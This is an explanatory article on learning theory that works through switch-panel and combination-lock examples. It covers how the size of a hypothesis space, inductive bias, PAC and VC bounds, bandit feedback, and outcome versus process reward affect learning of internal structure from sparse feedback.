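# How hypothesis-space size affects learning of internal structure from sparse feedback

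## What are the hypothesis space, the internal structure and the sparse feedback?

A hypothesis space is the set of all rules a learner could end up with. The term comes from machine learning, where a learner is anything that infers a rule from experience, such as a program that fits a curve to measurements, a neural network in training, or a child working out what a new word refers to. Several rules usually fit everything the learner has met so far, so the outcome also depends on how many candidate rules there are, which of them the learner favours and how much effort it takes to search them.

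Feedback is sparse when it is rare or carries little information, typically one success-or-failure verdict per attempt. Developers often train language models to reason with such feedback. The model writes a whole response, which is then marked correct or incorrect (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*). The mark gives no direct information about the internal structure of whatever produced the outcome, meaning its parts, the intermediate quantities it computes and how they combine, so that structure is harder to learn. Learning theorists, cognitive psychologists and engineers have each asked, in their own terms, when a learner can correctly infer internal structure from feedback on outcomes.

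### Twenty switches and a light

A panel has 20 switches and one light. The light is on when an odd number of three particular switches are up (one or all three) and off otherwise. This is a parity rule. The other 17 switches do nothing, but the learner does not know which three matter. On each trial, someone sets all 20 switches at random, and the learner guesses whether the light is on or off and receives one piece of feedback, right or wrong.

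A learner that knows it faces a three-switch parity rule on a panel of 20 switches has a hypothesis space of 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 rules, one for each way to pick the three switches. A learner that knows nothing about the panel must consider every possible rule. Twenty switches have 2^20 = 1,048,576 arrangements, and a rule may assign "on" or "off" to each arrangement independently, so there are 2^(2^20) possible rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

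A policy is a rule that gives the learner's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Here the situation is an arrangement of the switches and the action is a call, so a policy without randomness is one of those 2^(2^20) rules. Reward is the number that training adjusts the policy to increase, such as 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one.

Parity is a deliberately difficult rule to learn. Suppose the learner has hit on two of the three relevant switches and watches only those. Whatever their positions, the third is up half the time, so the light is on half the time, and the two correct switches predict the light no better than the idle ones. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) states more generally that, with uniformly random inputs, a parity is uncorrelated with every strict subset of the inputs that matter, so a learner has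 to identify them all.

### What the light does and how something computes it

One can describe the panel completely by listing whether the light is on for each arrangement. This list is a function. An implementation is a mechanism that computes the function, and one function has many implementations.

An engineer could build a lookup table with one entry for each of the more than a million arrangements, but its layout wouldn't show that 17 of the switches have no effect. A short program could instead go through the three relevant switches, add one to a count for each that is up, and turn the light on if the total is odd. A third design, a tree of pairwise comparisons, would check whether the first two relevant switches differ, then whether that answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) differs from the third switch (1 for up, 0 for down).

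All three devices light the lamp for the same switch arrangements, but their internal workings have little in common. If the first two relevant switches are both up, the count at that point is 2, the tree holds only "no difference", and the table has no intermediate quantity. These differences matter when the task changes. Suppose someone rewires the panel so that the light follows the majority of the same three switches. The count needs a new last step, "at least two" instead of "odd". The table needs 786,432 corrected entries. Changing the last step isn't enough for the tree, because its first comparison gives the same result for "both up" and "both down", and a majority rule has to distinguish them.

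*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a neural network's algorithm, the procedure it uses, from its circuit, the way that procedure is spread across the neurons. In the paper's experiments on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face), networks with the same algorithm spread it over about 154 to 254 effective neurons in a layer of 256, depending on the training method. The paper reports the same kind of shift on sparse parity, the family of rules that includes the switch panel.

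"The size of the hypothesis space" can therefore mean either the number of functions (1,140 or 2^(2^20)) or the number of implementations, and these can differ greatly. A small network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000 possible settings. That is far more than 1,140 but far fewer than the 2^(2^20) possible rules on 20 switches, so the network cannot compute most of those rules with any setting of its weights. Many settings also compute the same function, since swapping two neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. The number of programs that compute a given function has no upper limit, because a programmer can always add steps that do nothing.

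People sometimes use the number of weights as a third measure of size, but it is only a rough proxy. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) define a network's model class (their term for the hypothesis space) as all the functions that some setting of its weights can express. They add that the training procedure may reach only part of that class, so the effective space can be smaller than the nominal one. Theorems about how much feedback a learner needs are generally stated in terms of the size of the set of functions. But a search moves among implementations, and the internal structure it finds depends on which implementation it stops at.

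### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose a learner starts with all 2^(2^20) rules as possibilities and discards a rule only when a trial contradicts it. After it has seen the correct answers for a million different arrangements, 48,576 arrangements remain unseen. For any one of these, each surviving rule that turns the light on can be paired with another that turns it off but agrees on all other arrangements. Exactly half the surviving rules therefore predict "on" and half predict "off", so the learner has no basis for choosing either answer.

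This is essentially the argument that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made in 1980 in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. According to Ting's (2025) restatement in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, he proved that a learner without a bias cannot outperform memorisation. This is now usually called inductive bias, a neutral term for whatever makes a learner prefer one candidate over another that fits the feedback equally well.

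Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used the unbiased learner as a control on a smaller problem, with seven binary inputs and 128 possible arrangements of them. They fixed the answers for 64 arrangements, which left 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, functions that fitted perfectly. The unbiased learner picked one of these functions at random and scored no better than chance on the other 64 arrangements. Neural networks that fitted the same 64 answers did much better when the target function was simple, and those with a stronger built-in bias towards simple functions did best.

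A bias can exclude hypotheses or rank them. Sterkenburg and colleagues, following Mitchell's later textbook, call these restriction and preference biases. A learner that considers only the 1,140 parity rules has a restriction bias, while one that considers every rule but favours those that depend on few switches has a preference bias. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and Desjardins made a related distinction between representational bias, which determines what the space contains, and procedural bias, which determines how the learner searches it.

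Restriction is the riskier of the two. If the light follows the majority of three switches, none of the 1,140 parity rules is correct, and the best of them is right on only half of the arrangements, no better than guessing. More trials can't fix this, because the correct rule isn't in the space. Statisticians call the error of the best hypothesis in the space the approximation error.

A prior expresses an inductive bias as a probability for each candidate before any feedback. A learner with no opinion about which switches matter gives each parity rule 1/1,140. Another might suspect that the electrician wired neighbouring switches together, and put half of its probability on the 18 triples of adjacent switches, so that each of those gets 1/36 and each of the remaining 1,122 gets 1/2,244. The space is the same size for both learners, but they will behave quite differently on the same early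 trials. Nobody writes down a prior for a neural network, but Mingard and colleagues define the prior probability of a function as the chance that the network computes it when its weights are set at random. Functions with a larger share of the weight settings therefore get more of the prior, which is one way the number of implementations affects the choice among functions.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

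Researchers use "sparse reward" for at least three different conditions. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) remark in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that only a handful of the studies that attribute a task's difficulty to sparse reward define the term. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) calls rewards "sparse" if they come neither immediately nor at the very end, and "delayed" if they come at the end, which many other authors would call the standard sparse case.

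Feedback can be sparse because the learner gets **few verdicts** in total, perhaps because each check is slow. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as M = kB/τ, where M is the number of verdicts, B the time available, τ the time one check takes and k the number of checks that can run in parallel. A million one-hour checks, run one after another, take 114 years. Testing code for a graphics processor takes roughly 2 to 30 minutes per attempt, and a real chemical synthesis takes anything from an hour to several weeks. The paper reasonably treats slow checking as a separate problem from sparse reward, but if the learner has a deadline, both leave it with few verdicts.

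Feedback can be sparse because it arrives only after the learner has acted many times. On the panel, the learner might call 20 arrangements in a row and only then learn how many calls were right. This is an outcome reward, a single score for a whole attempt, whereas a process reward would score each step, here each call. With an outcome reward, the learner must also work out which of its actions deserve the credit, a problem known as credit assignment. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a language model to repair software, the model issues about ten commands per attempt, and the final reward does not show which of them mattered.

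Feedback can be sparse because success is rare, even when verdicts are plentiful and prompt. If the task on the panel is changed so that the learner must name the three relevant switches, a random guess is right once in 1,140 times, and each "no" eliminates only one candidate. In the original task, a random call is right half the time. The hidden rule and the 1,140 candidates are the same in both versions, but a typical verdict carries less information when the learner must name the switches.

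Feedback can be rare, late or both. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call reward spatially sparse when few actions earn it and temporally sparse when it arrives only after a sequence of actions. Naming the triple has only spatially sparse reward, and the run of 20 calls with a final tally has only temporally sparse reward. If a run earned a reward only when all 20 calls were right, the reward would be sparse in both senses, and a learner guessing at random would succeed about once in a million runs.

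Rarity and shortage, however, make each other worse. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For a learner that names triples at random and gets 100 verdicts, this chance is about 8 per cent.

Rare success is a particular problem in training language models. A base model is a language model after pretraining on a large body of text and before reward training, and its coverage is the probability it already gives to good responses. If coverage is so low that no sampled response succeeds, every reward is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh explain that the training signal is then zero too, so the model's weights don't change. *What Broke & Why* reports nearly this situation for a model with 14 billion parameters on real software bugs. The training method compared the scores of attempts within a group, but in almost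 every group all the attempts failed, so their scores were identical and gave no training signal.

Molinghen and Lenaerts define reward density as the fraction of possible transitions between situations that give more than the baseline reward, and call reward sparse when that fraction is positive but far below 1. They then built a small environment to show that density does not measure how hard reward is to reach. Three of its 101 transitions led to the goal, a density of about 3 per cent. Blocking up to four unrewarded transitions raised the density, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often, because the blocked transitions had been useful routes to the goal.

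### Four obstacles

A learner on the panel can fail for four reasons, which require different remedies. An observer who sees only that the learner is not improving can easily mistake one reason for another.

A learner may have too little information. After two or three trials, many of the 1,140 rules still fit, and the learner can't identify the true one however well it reasons. Sample complexity is the number of examples or attempts a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence.

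A learner may have a poor prior. If the switches that matter are the 2nd, 9th and 17th, a learner that favoured neighbouring switches starts by giving each adjacent triple about 62 times the probability of the true one, and it needs trials to overcome that. If it had ruled out scattered triples altogether, it could never learn the right answer.

Finding a good candidate may take too much computation or too many tries, which is a separate problem from getting enough feedback to recognise one. A computer can check 1,140 rules against a record of trials almost instantly. With 1,000 switches of which ten matter, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 candidates. The number of trials needed to single one out grows far more slowly than the number of candidates, so a learner can have a record that fits only one rule and still be unable to find that rule.

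Finally, the true candidate may not be identifiable, meaning that no amount of the available feedback could single it out. Suppose a hidden rod joins switches 4 and 9, so that they always move together. A rule that uses switch 4 and an otherwise identical rule that uses switch 9 will then agree on every trial. Cutting the rod would make it possible to tell them apart, because the switches could then be set separately. Even a change like that would not separate the running count from the tree of comparisons. They agree on all 1,048,576 arrangements, so a learner rewarded only for right calls earns the same with either. To tell which one it has learned, someone has to open the device or give it a different task.

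## How many trials does it take to single out one candidate?

The number of trials depends on what the learner knows before the first one. *On Learning Sets and Functions* (Natarajan, 1989) describes two extremes. A learner that knows nothing about a rule in advance can conclude nothing about cases it hasn't seen, while one that has narrowed the rule to two candidates needs a single well-chosen example. Most problems lie in between, and there the number of trials can grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates or with the number itself. For the switch panel, which has 1,140 possible rules, logarithmic growth means 11 trials and linear growth means several hundred.

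### A bound for any finite set of candidates

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed the framework that most of this theory uses. A learner that sees random examples may get an unrepresentative sample, and it may never see the rarer cases, so Valiant required only that it find, with high probability, a rule that is right on nearly all cases. In today's notation, ε is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Learning theorists call a learner probably approximately correct, or PAC, if it can meet these limits for any ε and δ above zero.

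Let H be the hypothesis space and |H| the number of candidates in it, one of which is correct. The learner sees m examples, each drawn independently from the same fixed source and given with its correct answer, and returns any candidate that fits them all. It may return a bad candidate, meaning one with an error rate above ε, if that candidate happens to fit all m examples.

A bad candidate is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, so it survives one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so it survives all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and 101 examples, that bound is about 1 in 42,000. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, pictures the cases on which a bad candidate differs from the truth as a large region. A sizeable sample is likely to include at least one example from that region, which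 is enough to eliminate the candidate.

There may be many bad candidates, though, and the learner is safe only if none survives. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, and H contains fewer than |H| bad candidates. The chance that any of them survives is therefore less than |H|(1 − ε)^m. Because 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is in turn less than |H|e^(−εm), which is no more than δ when

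m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the 1,140 parity rules with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 7.04 and 3.00, and the bound is 101 examples.

Ngo credits this theorem to Valiant. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) reproduces the proof and credits it to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, who published *Occam's razor* (1987). Rivest's attribution seems better. The framework is Valiant's, but the bound in his paper is for draws from an urn holding S types of marble. Drawing 2h(S + ln h) marbles is enough, with probability above 1 − 1/h, to see types that make up all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. That number grows in proportion to S because finding one type gives no information about the others.

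The finite-class bound grows with the logarithm of the class size because each new example multiplies a bad candidate's chance of fitting all the data by the same factor. Doubling the class therefore adds a fixed number of examples to the bound, about seven at ε = 0.1. Squaring the size of the class, from 1,140 candidates to 1.3 million, raises the bound only from 101 to 171.

The logarithm can also be read as the length, in bits, of the string needed to name one candidate. Kearns and Vazirani explain in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* that a short string is enough to name a member of a small class, while a typical member of a large class needs a long one. That length is log2|H|, so the bound is about seven examples per bit. Training the small network described earlier, with its 2^16,000 settings, would take at most about 111,000 examples. A learner that stores its examples in a table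 gets no such guarantee, because its rule is the table itself, which grows as fast as the data.

The bound holds only if the correct rule is in H and the test cases come from the same source as the examples. Natarajan imagines someone who learns what a sports car is by standing on a street corner in Pittsburgh. He should be good at recognizing sports cars in Pittsburgh, but could do badly in Beverly Hills. The bound also leaves out the computation needed to find a candidate that fits.

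### Infinitely many candidates

The formula gives no finite number when H is infinite, yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) gives the example of a man of "medium build", defined as weighing 150 to 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0". These ranges form a rectangle on a chart of weight against height, and there are infinitely many possible rectangles. A learner that draws the tightest rectangle around the positive examples still needs at most (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, which is 176 for the targets used above.

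For an infinite class, the number of trials needed depends on how many different ways its members can label a given set of points. A class shatters a set of points if every possible way of labeling them "in" or "out" matches some member of the class. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2. They shatter any two points but can't shatter three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of 4.

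Once a sample has more than d points, the number of ways a class of VC dimension d can label it grows as a power of the sample size instead of doubling with each new point. Infinitely many candidates then behave on the sample like a finite and fairly small set, and d takes the place of ln|H|. Blumer and colleagues proved that a learner can meet every ε and δ, whatever distribution the examples come from, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The larger of (4/ε) log2(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log2(13/ε) examples is then enough. For the rectangles this gives about 2,250, nearly thirteen times as many as the direct argument gives, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows than for estimating that number.

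VC dimension is useful for finite classes too. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d candidates, so the dimension never exceeds log2|H|, but it can be far smaller. Blumer and colleagues consider rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. On 20 switches there are between 2^190 and 2^400 such rules, but their VC dimension is at most 21, so counting candidates would exaggerate the difficulty roughly tenfold or more. In contrast, the set of all finite unions of intervals can reproduce any labelling of any number of points, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample size is enough for all of its members. If the learner knows that the rule uses at most s intervals, the dimension drops to 2s.

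### How much one verdict is worth

These bounds state how many examples are sufficient. Information theory gives a minimum. Suppose that before a trial the learner expects the verdict "yes" with probability p. The average information in the verdict, its entropy, is

h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 1/2. At p = 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, at p = 0.01 it is 0.08, and at p = 0.001 only 0.01. A rare success is very informative when it comes, but the learner nearly always gets the failure it expected.

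Ten yes-or-no verdicts can come out in 2^10 = 1,024 different ways, but the panel has 1,140 candidate rules. Whatever questions the learner asks, at least two rules must produce the same ten verdicts, and it can't tell those two apart. In general, a learner needs at least log2|H| verdicts to be sure of identifying the correct candidate. Rivest makes the same point about examples, each of which provides at most one bit. If all the candidates are equally likely, the average number of verdicts can't be lower than log2|H| either. A learner with good reason to favour some candidates can do better on average by testing those first.

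### The panel under four strategies

The table applies these results to the switch panel, to a larger panel on which ten of 1,000 switches matter, and to the original panel when the learner knows nothing about the rule. The last two columns show how each strategy performs as the space grows.

| | Parity of 3 out of 20 switches | Parity of 10 out of 1,000 switches | Any rule on 20 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
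| Candidates | 1,140 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2^1,048,576 |
| Best yes-or-no questions | 11 | 78 | 1,048,576 |
| Random labelled trials, to identify the rule with 95% confidence | 15 | 83 | about 17.7 million |
| General bound, for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 | 101 | 570 | about 7.3 million |
| Guessing whole rules, on average | about 570 | 1.3 × 10^23 | more than 10^315,000 |

The best questions split the remaining candidates in half. "Is at least one of the rule's three switches among switches 1 to 4?" is a good first question because the answer is yes for 580 rules and no for 560. A learner that is allowed to set the switches itself can get a slightly more even split from an ordinary trial. If it puts six switches up and the rest down, the light comes on under 566 rules and stays off under 574.

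Random arrangements do almost as well. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all arrangements, so each trial has an even chance of eliminating any given wrong rule. After m trials the expected number of wrong rules left is 1,139/2^m, which is about 1.1 after ten trials and 0.035 after fifteen. The chance that at least one wrong rule survives fifteen trials is therefore at most 3.5 per cent. The learner only needs to hear whether each call was right or wrong, because there are only two possible calls. If it calls "on" and hears "wrong", it can infer that the light is off.

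The general bound is much higher, at 101 trials, because it has to hold for every set of 1,140 rules and every way of choosing the arrangements. Some sets contain wrong rules that err on barely more than 10 per cent of cases, and ruling these out takes many trials. On the panel, every wrong rule errs half the time, so it has a 1/2 chance of surviving each trial. Using that chance in the same derivation again gives 15.

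A learner that instead names a triple and hears "right" or "wrong" has to test the candidates one at a time, which takes about 570 guesses on average and up to 1,139 in the worst case. The first guess yields about 0.01 bits on average, because it has a 1-in-1,140 chance of yielding all 10.15 bits and otherwise yields 0.0013. Each later guess yields a little more as fewer candidates remain, but the average over the whole search is still under 0.02 bits per guess.

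When any rule is possible, the bound exceeds the number of different inputs. There are only 1,048,576 arrangements, so a learner that could set the switches itself could try each one once and memorise the results. Even the best possible questions would take exactly as many trials. With random arrangements the learner needs far more, about 17.7 million, because most of the later draws repeat arrangements it has already seen.

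### Many candidates per verdict, or one

The strategies in the first column need different numbers of trials because the learner submits different things for judgement. About half the candidates agree with any call of "on" or "off", so either verdict eliminates about half of them, and the number of trials grows with log|H|. Only one candidate agrees with a named triple, so a "no" eliminates just that one, and the number of trials grows with |H|. Going from the small panel to the large one multiplies the number of trials by about seven for on/off calls and by more than 10^20 for named triples.

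Valiant's framework guards against the linear case by giving the learner random cases that fit the concept, as well as letting it ask whether a case of its own choosing fits. He pointed out that if a concept were true of only one case, a learner without such examples would need an exponential search, or a more powerful source of answers, to find that case. The same difficulty arises when an attempt has many steps and earns a reward only if all of them are right.

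*PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) works out the range of trial numbers between halving the candidates and guessing them one at a time. Its example is a patient with an infection caused by one of K species of bacteria. Each available drug kills a known subset of the species, so giving a drug tests whether the cause is in that subset. If each drug kills only one species, identifying the cause among 100 species can take 99 trials. If there are drugs that kill about half of the remaining candidates each time, it takes seven. A drug that kills every remaining candidate may cure the patient but doesn't help identify the cause.

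Hutton and colleagues turn this into a measure called the query dimension, D. For each input, they work out how many permitted questions the learner would need to tell the remaining labels apart, then add up these numbers over the inputs. Any learner needs on the order of D/ε examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best general method they give needs about D²/ε, but the number falls to about D/ε if the permitted questions can always split the remaining labels into two groups of similar size.

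### Many possible answers and one right one

Most tasks have more than two possible answers, so being told that an answer is wrong reveals much less than it would with only two. Learning theorists call this right-or-wrong signal bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a player sees what the chosen arm pays but not what the others would have paid. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compared learners that see the correct label with learners that are told only whether their guess was right. When at least one candidate is always correct, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8K log K, where K is the number of labels.

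*PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) determines the corresponding number of trials, up to logarithmic factors. Its example is a new disease for which each patient responds to exactly one of the available drugs, and each treatment shows only whether that drug worked. With c trials on patients of the same type and one final guess, a doctor can find the right drug only if it is among the c + 1 or fewer drugs tried or guessed. The number of trials needed therefore depends on the number of possible drugs for each type of patient, added up over all types.

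Suppose there are 50 types of patient and 100 drugs, and that the cure for one type gives no information about the cure for another. There are then 100^50 = 10^100 possible rules. A doctor who saw the correct drug after each patient would have 50 facts to learn. With only right-or-wrong feedback, the doctor has up to 99 wrong drugs to eliminate for each type, or 4,950 in all. That is far more than log2|H|, which is about 332, but far less than 10^100. Because the doctor gets separate feedback on each type, the number of eliminations grows in proportion to the number of drugs per type rather than the number of complete rules.

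Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this minimum. An older approach guesses uniformly among all K labels and obtains a labelled example only when the guess is right, which takes about K verdicts on average. The new method first uses such guesses to learn a rule that narrows each case down to about K/2 labels. It then guesses only within that shorter list, learns to halve it again, and continues until one label is left. Each stage needs fewer verdicts per labelled example than the one before.

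When several answers are correct, yes-or-no feedback tells the learner only whether the one answer it tried is among them. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that if the number of labels is finite, this feedback is still enough to learn every class that is learnable from complete lists of the correct answers.

These realizable results assume that some candidate is perfect. Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, drop that assumption. In a contextual bandit problem the learner sees a situation, takes one action and observes the reward for that action alone. There is no sequence of actions and hence no credit to divide. Rewards are s-sparse if, in every situation, the rewards of all the actions add up to at most s. For a question with one right answer, s = 1. Erez and colleagues proved that a learner can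 find a policy within ε of the best in a class Π, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about

(s/ε² + |A|/ε) × log(|Π|/δ)

trials, where |A| is the number of actions. They also proved that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² appears because the best policy may itself fail sometimes, and telling a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 61 per cent takes on the order of 1/0.01² trials.

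With 100 actions, one right answer per situation and ε = 0.01, each term in the brackets is 10,000. Standard methods that ignore sparsity replace the whole bracket with |A|/ε², which is a million. The best earlier result to exploit sparsity had the right first term, but its second was |A|^9, or |A|^7 for problems with a single right answer. With 100 actions, even |A|^7 is 10^14. Rare success therefore adds far fewer trials than older theory suggested, and the number of trials still depends on the size of the policy class only through its logarithm.

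The paper's second method uses rare verdicts to test many policies at once. The learner first takes random actions for about |A|/ε trials, up to a logarithmic factor, and uses the results to build a mixture of policies that tries promising actions more often. It then follows this mixture on about half of the remaining trials, acts at random on the others, and scores every policy in Π on the same record. Each success earns credit for every policy that would have chosen the same action, and the credit is larger if the learner was unlikely to try that action.

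This saving depends on judging the learner only by its final policy. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) states that its guarantee covers the final classifier and does not limit errors during training. If those errors also matter, as they do when the trials involve patients, the usual measure is regret, the reward lost compared with following the best candidate from the start. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) shows that the lowest achievable regret over T rounds is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of |H| + √T and √(KT log|H|). With K = 100 labels and a million rounds, 1,140 candidates give a regret of about 2,100, from the first expression. With 10^100 candidates, the second expression is smaller, so the factor of √K is unavoidable and regret is about 150,000.

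A logarithmic bound can also assume data that would take many more trials to collect. *Greedy Is Enough* (Majumdar, 2026) considers a software agent with M available tools, of which only k affect the reward. Under a linear model of reward, a simple greedy procedure identifies the k useful tools from about k × d × log M trials, where d is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Without such sparsity, the number of trials needed grows at least in proportion to M. But the theorem also requires about d × log M trials of every useful tool, which already adds up to about k × d × log M. A large share of the data must therefore come from the tools that the procedure is meant to discover. An agent that chose among all M tools at random would need about M × d × log M trials to collect that many, which is again roughly proportional to M.

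## What does it cost when reward comes only at the end of a long sequence?

A lock that opens to one 20-digit binary code has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible codes. With an outcome reward, the lock shows only whether it has opened, so each failed attempt eliminates one code and a learner needs about 524,000 attempts on average. With a process reward, the lock marks every digit right or wrong, so the learner can work out the code after one attempt by flipping the digits marked wrong.

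Suppose a lock shows how many digits are right but not which ones. The learner still gets only one number at the end of each attempt, yet it can work out the code in at most 20 attempts by changing one digit at a time and seeing whether the count goes up or down. Late feedback alone therefore doesn't explain the half-million attempts.

### Trying policies and trying actions

Suppose a task takes H steps with A possible actions at each, and the learner wants the best policy in some class Π. An episode is one complete run through the task. The learner could run every policy in the class and keep the one with the highest average reward. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of episodes this takes as about |Π|/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the largest acceptable gap in average reward between the chosen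 policy and the best one. As with contextual bandits, the 1/ε² factor allows for good policies that sometimes fail.

Alternatively, the learner could act at random for all H steps and use the records to evaluate every policy at once. A record is evidence about a policy only if that policy would have taken the same action at every step, which happens about once in A^H episodes. To compensate, the learner multiplies each matching reward by A^H. The resulting estimates are right on average but vary widely, and making them reliable takes about A^H log|Π|/ε² episodes. Chaudhry and Ren credit this bound to Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2000) in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Sham Kakade. Learning from labelled examples involves the same logarithm but not the factor of A^H, because one example can test every candidate,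 while an episode tests only the policies that would have acted the same way throughout.

Whether random calls or trying each rule in turn takes fewer runs depends on the hypothesis class. In the version of the switch panel that rewards only a run of 20 right calls, random calls succeed about once in a million runs, although one success would give the learner 20 correct answers, almost certainly enough to identify the rule. A learner that tries each of the 1,140 parity rules for a whole run finds the right one after about 570 runs on average. For the small network with 2^16,000 settings, trying every setting is infeasible, while random calls need about a million runs multiplied by 11,000, the natural logarithm of the number of settings.

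No method avoids both requirements for every class. Jia and colleagues cite a proof that some classes need on the order of min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε² episodes, where S is the number of situations that can arise. Chaudhry and Ren's example, a binary tree with a reward at a single leaf, is another form of the code lock.

The SA term suggests one way to reduce the number of attempts. If a warning light comes on as soon as someone enters a wrong digit, there are only about 40 situations (20 positions, with the light on or off). A learner that knows what the light means can then open the lock in at most 21 attempts, even though the reward still comes only at the end.

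Structure in the policy class can also reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose a machine has one button and shows one of a million pictures at each of 20 steps. Each policy presses the button only when one particular picture appears at one particular step, so there are 20 million policies. The button allows 2^20 sequences of actions, but no policy in the class presses it more than once per episode, which leaves 21 sequences. The learner can record episodes in which it never presses the button, or presses it once at a random step, and use them to judge all 20 million policies together. For classes like this, Jia and colleagues showed that the number of episodes needed grows no faster than H³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, however many pictures there are.

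They generalise the example with a measure called spanning capacity. This is the largest number of different situation–action pairs that the policies in a class can reach at one step of any deterministic task. It is 21 for the button policies and never exceeds the smallest of A^H, |Π| and SA. If the learner can restart a simulator from any situation, the amount of simulation it needs is proportional to the spanning capacity, apart from factors of H and log|Π|.

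A learner that must begin every episode at the start may need far more data than one that can start partway through. Jia and colleagues proved this with a task that begins at one of 2^(2H) combination locks, chosen at random. The learner would have to visit the same lock many times to work out its combination, but it almost never sees a lock twice. They also give a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, a small set of core policies must be able to reproduce every episode of every other policy, except for episodes that pass through a few known situations.

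### When one total is nearly as good as a reward for each step

On the lock that counts correct digits, the final number is the sum of the rewards for each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies such totals for a learner that has only stored episodes and cannot experiment. Its method finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, which for the lock means solving simultaneous equations. It then adds these estimates to the episodes so that any algorithm designed for process rewards can use them.

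The method works only if the stored episodes cover what the learner will later want to do. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by the ratio between how often a policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the same pair occurs in the data. If the data consist of random attempts at the lock, the right digit appears in each position half the time, so the ratio is 2. For whole sequences the ratio would be 1,048,576, because the complete code turns up only once in that many attempts. Many researchers had thought that outcome reward was inherently harder because a learner would need good coverage of whole sequences. Jia and colleagues proved that coverage of single steps is enough. The error in judging a policy is at most on the order of

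H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n),

where C is the step-level ratio, |R| the number of candidate reward rules, δ the accepted chance of failure and n the number of stored episodes.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how many more episodes a learner needs when it sees only the total reward. When each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and coverage is good, a learner needs about H⁴/ε² episodes with totals, compared with H³/ε² with step rewards, where H is the number of steps. A 20-step task therefore takes about 20 times as many episodes with totals. Ren and Xie found the same extra factor of H in a task with two actions, one situation per step and no uncertainty about where each action leads, so the factor must come from compressing H rewards into one total.

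A learner that collects its own episodes has to find the rewarding situations first. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that Õ(C_cov H³/ε²) episodes are enough, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors and the formula leaves out a term for the complexity of the learner's candidate functions. C_cov is the task's coverability, a measure that Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced:

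C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h, s, a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Here d(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in situation s at step h and takes action a, and μ(s, a) is the probability of the same pair at that step in an imaginary dataset. Coverability is the worst ratio under the best possible dataset. The learner doesn't need this dataset or any information about its contents.

The same number can be calculated more easily. At each step, every situation–action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. Adding these probabilities gives a total for that step, and coverability is the largest total over all the steps. On the counting lock, one policy is certain to enter a 0 at a given position and another is certain to enter a 1, so coverability is 2. It is never more than S × A, and Xie and colleagues point out that it can be far smaller. A video game may have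 a huge number of screens, but if a few hidden states determine what happens next, coverability depends on the number of hidden states rather than the number of screens.

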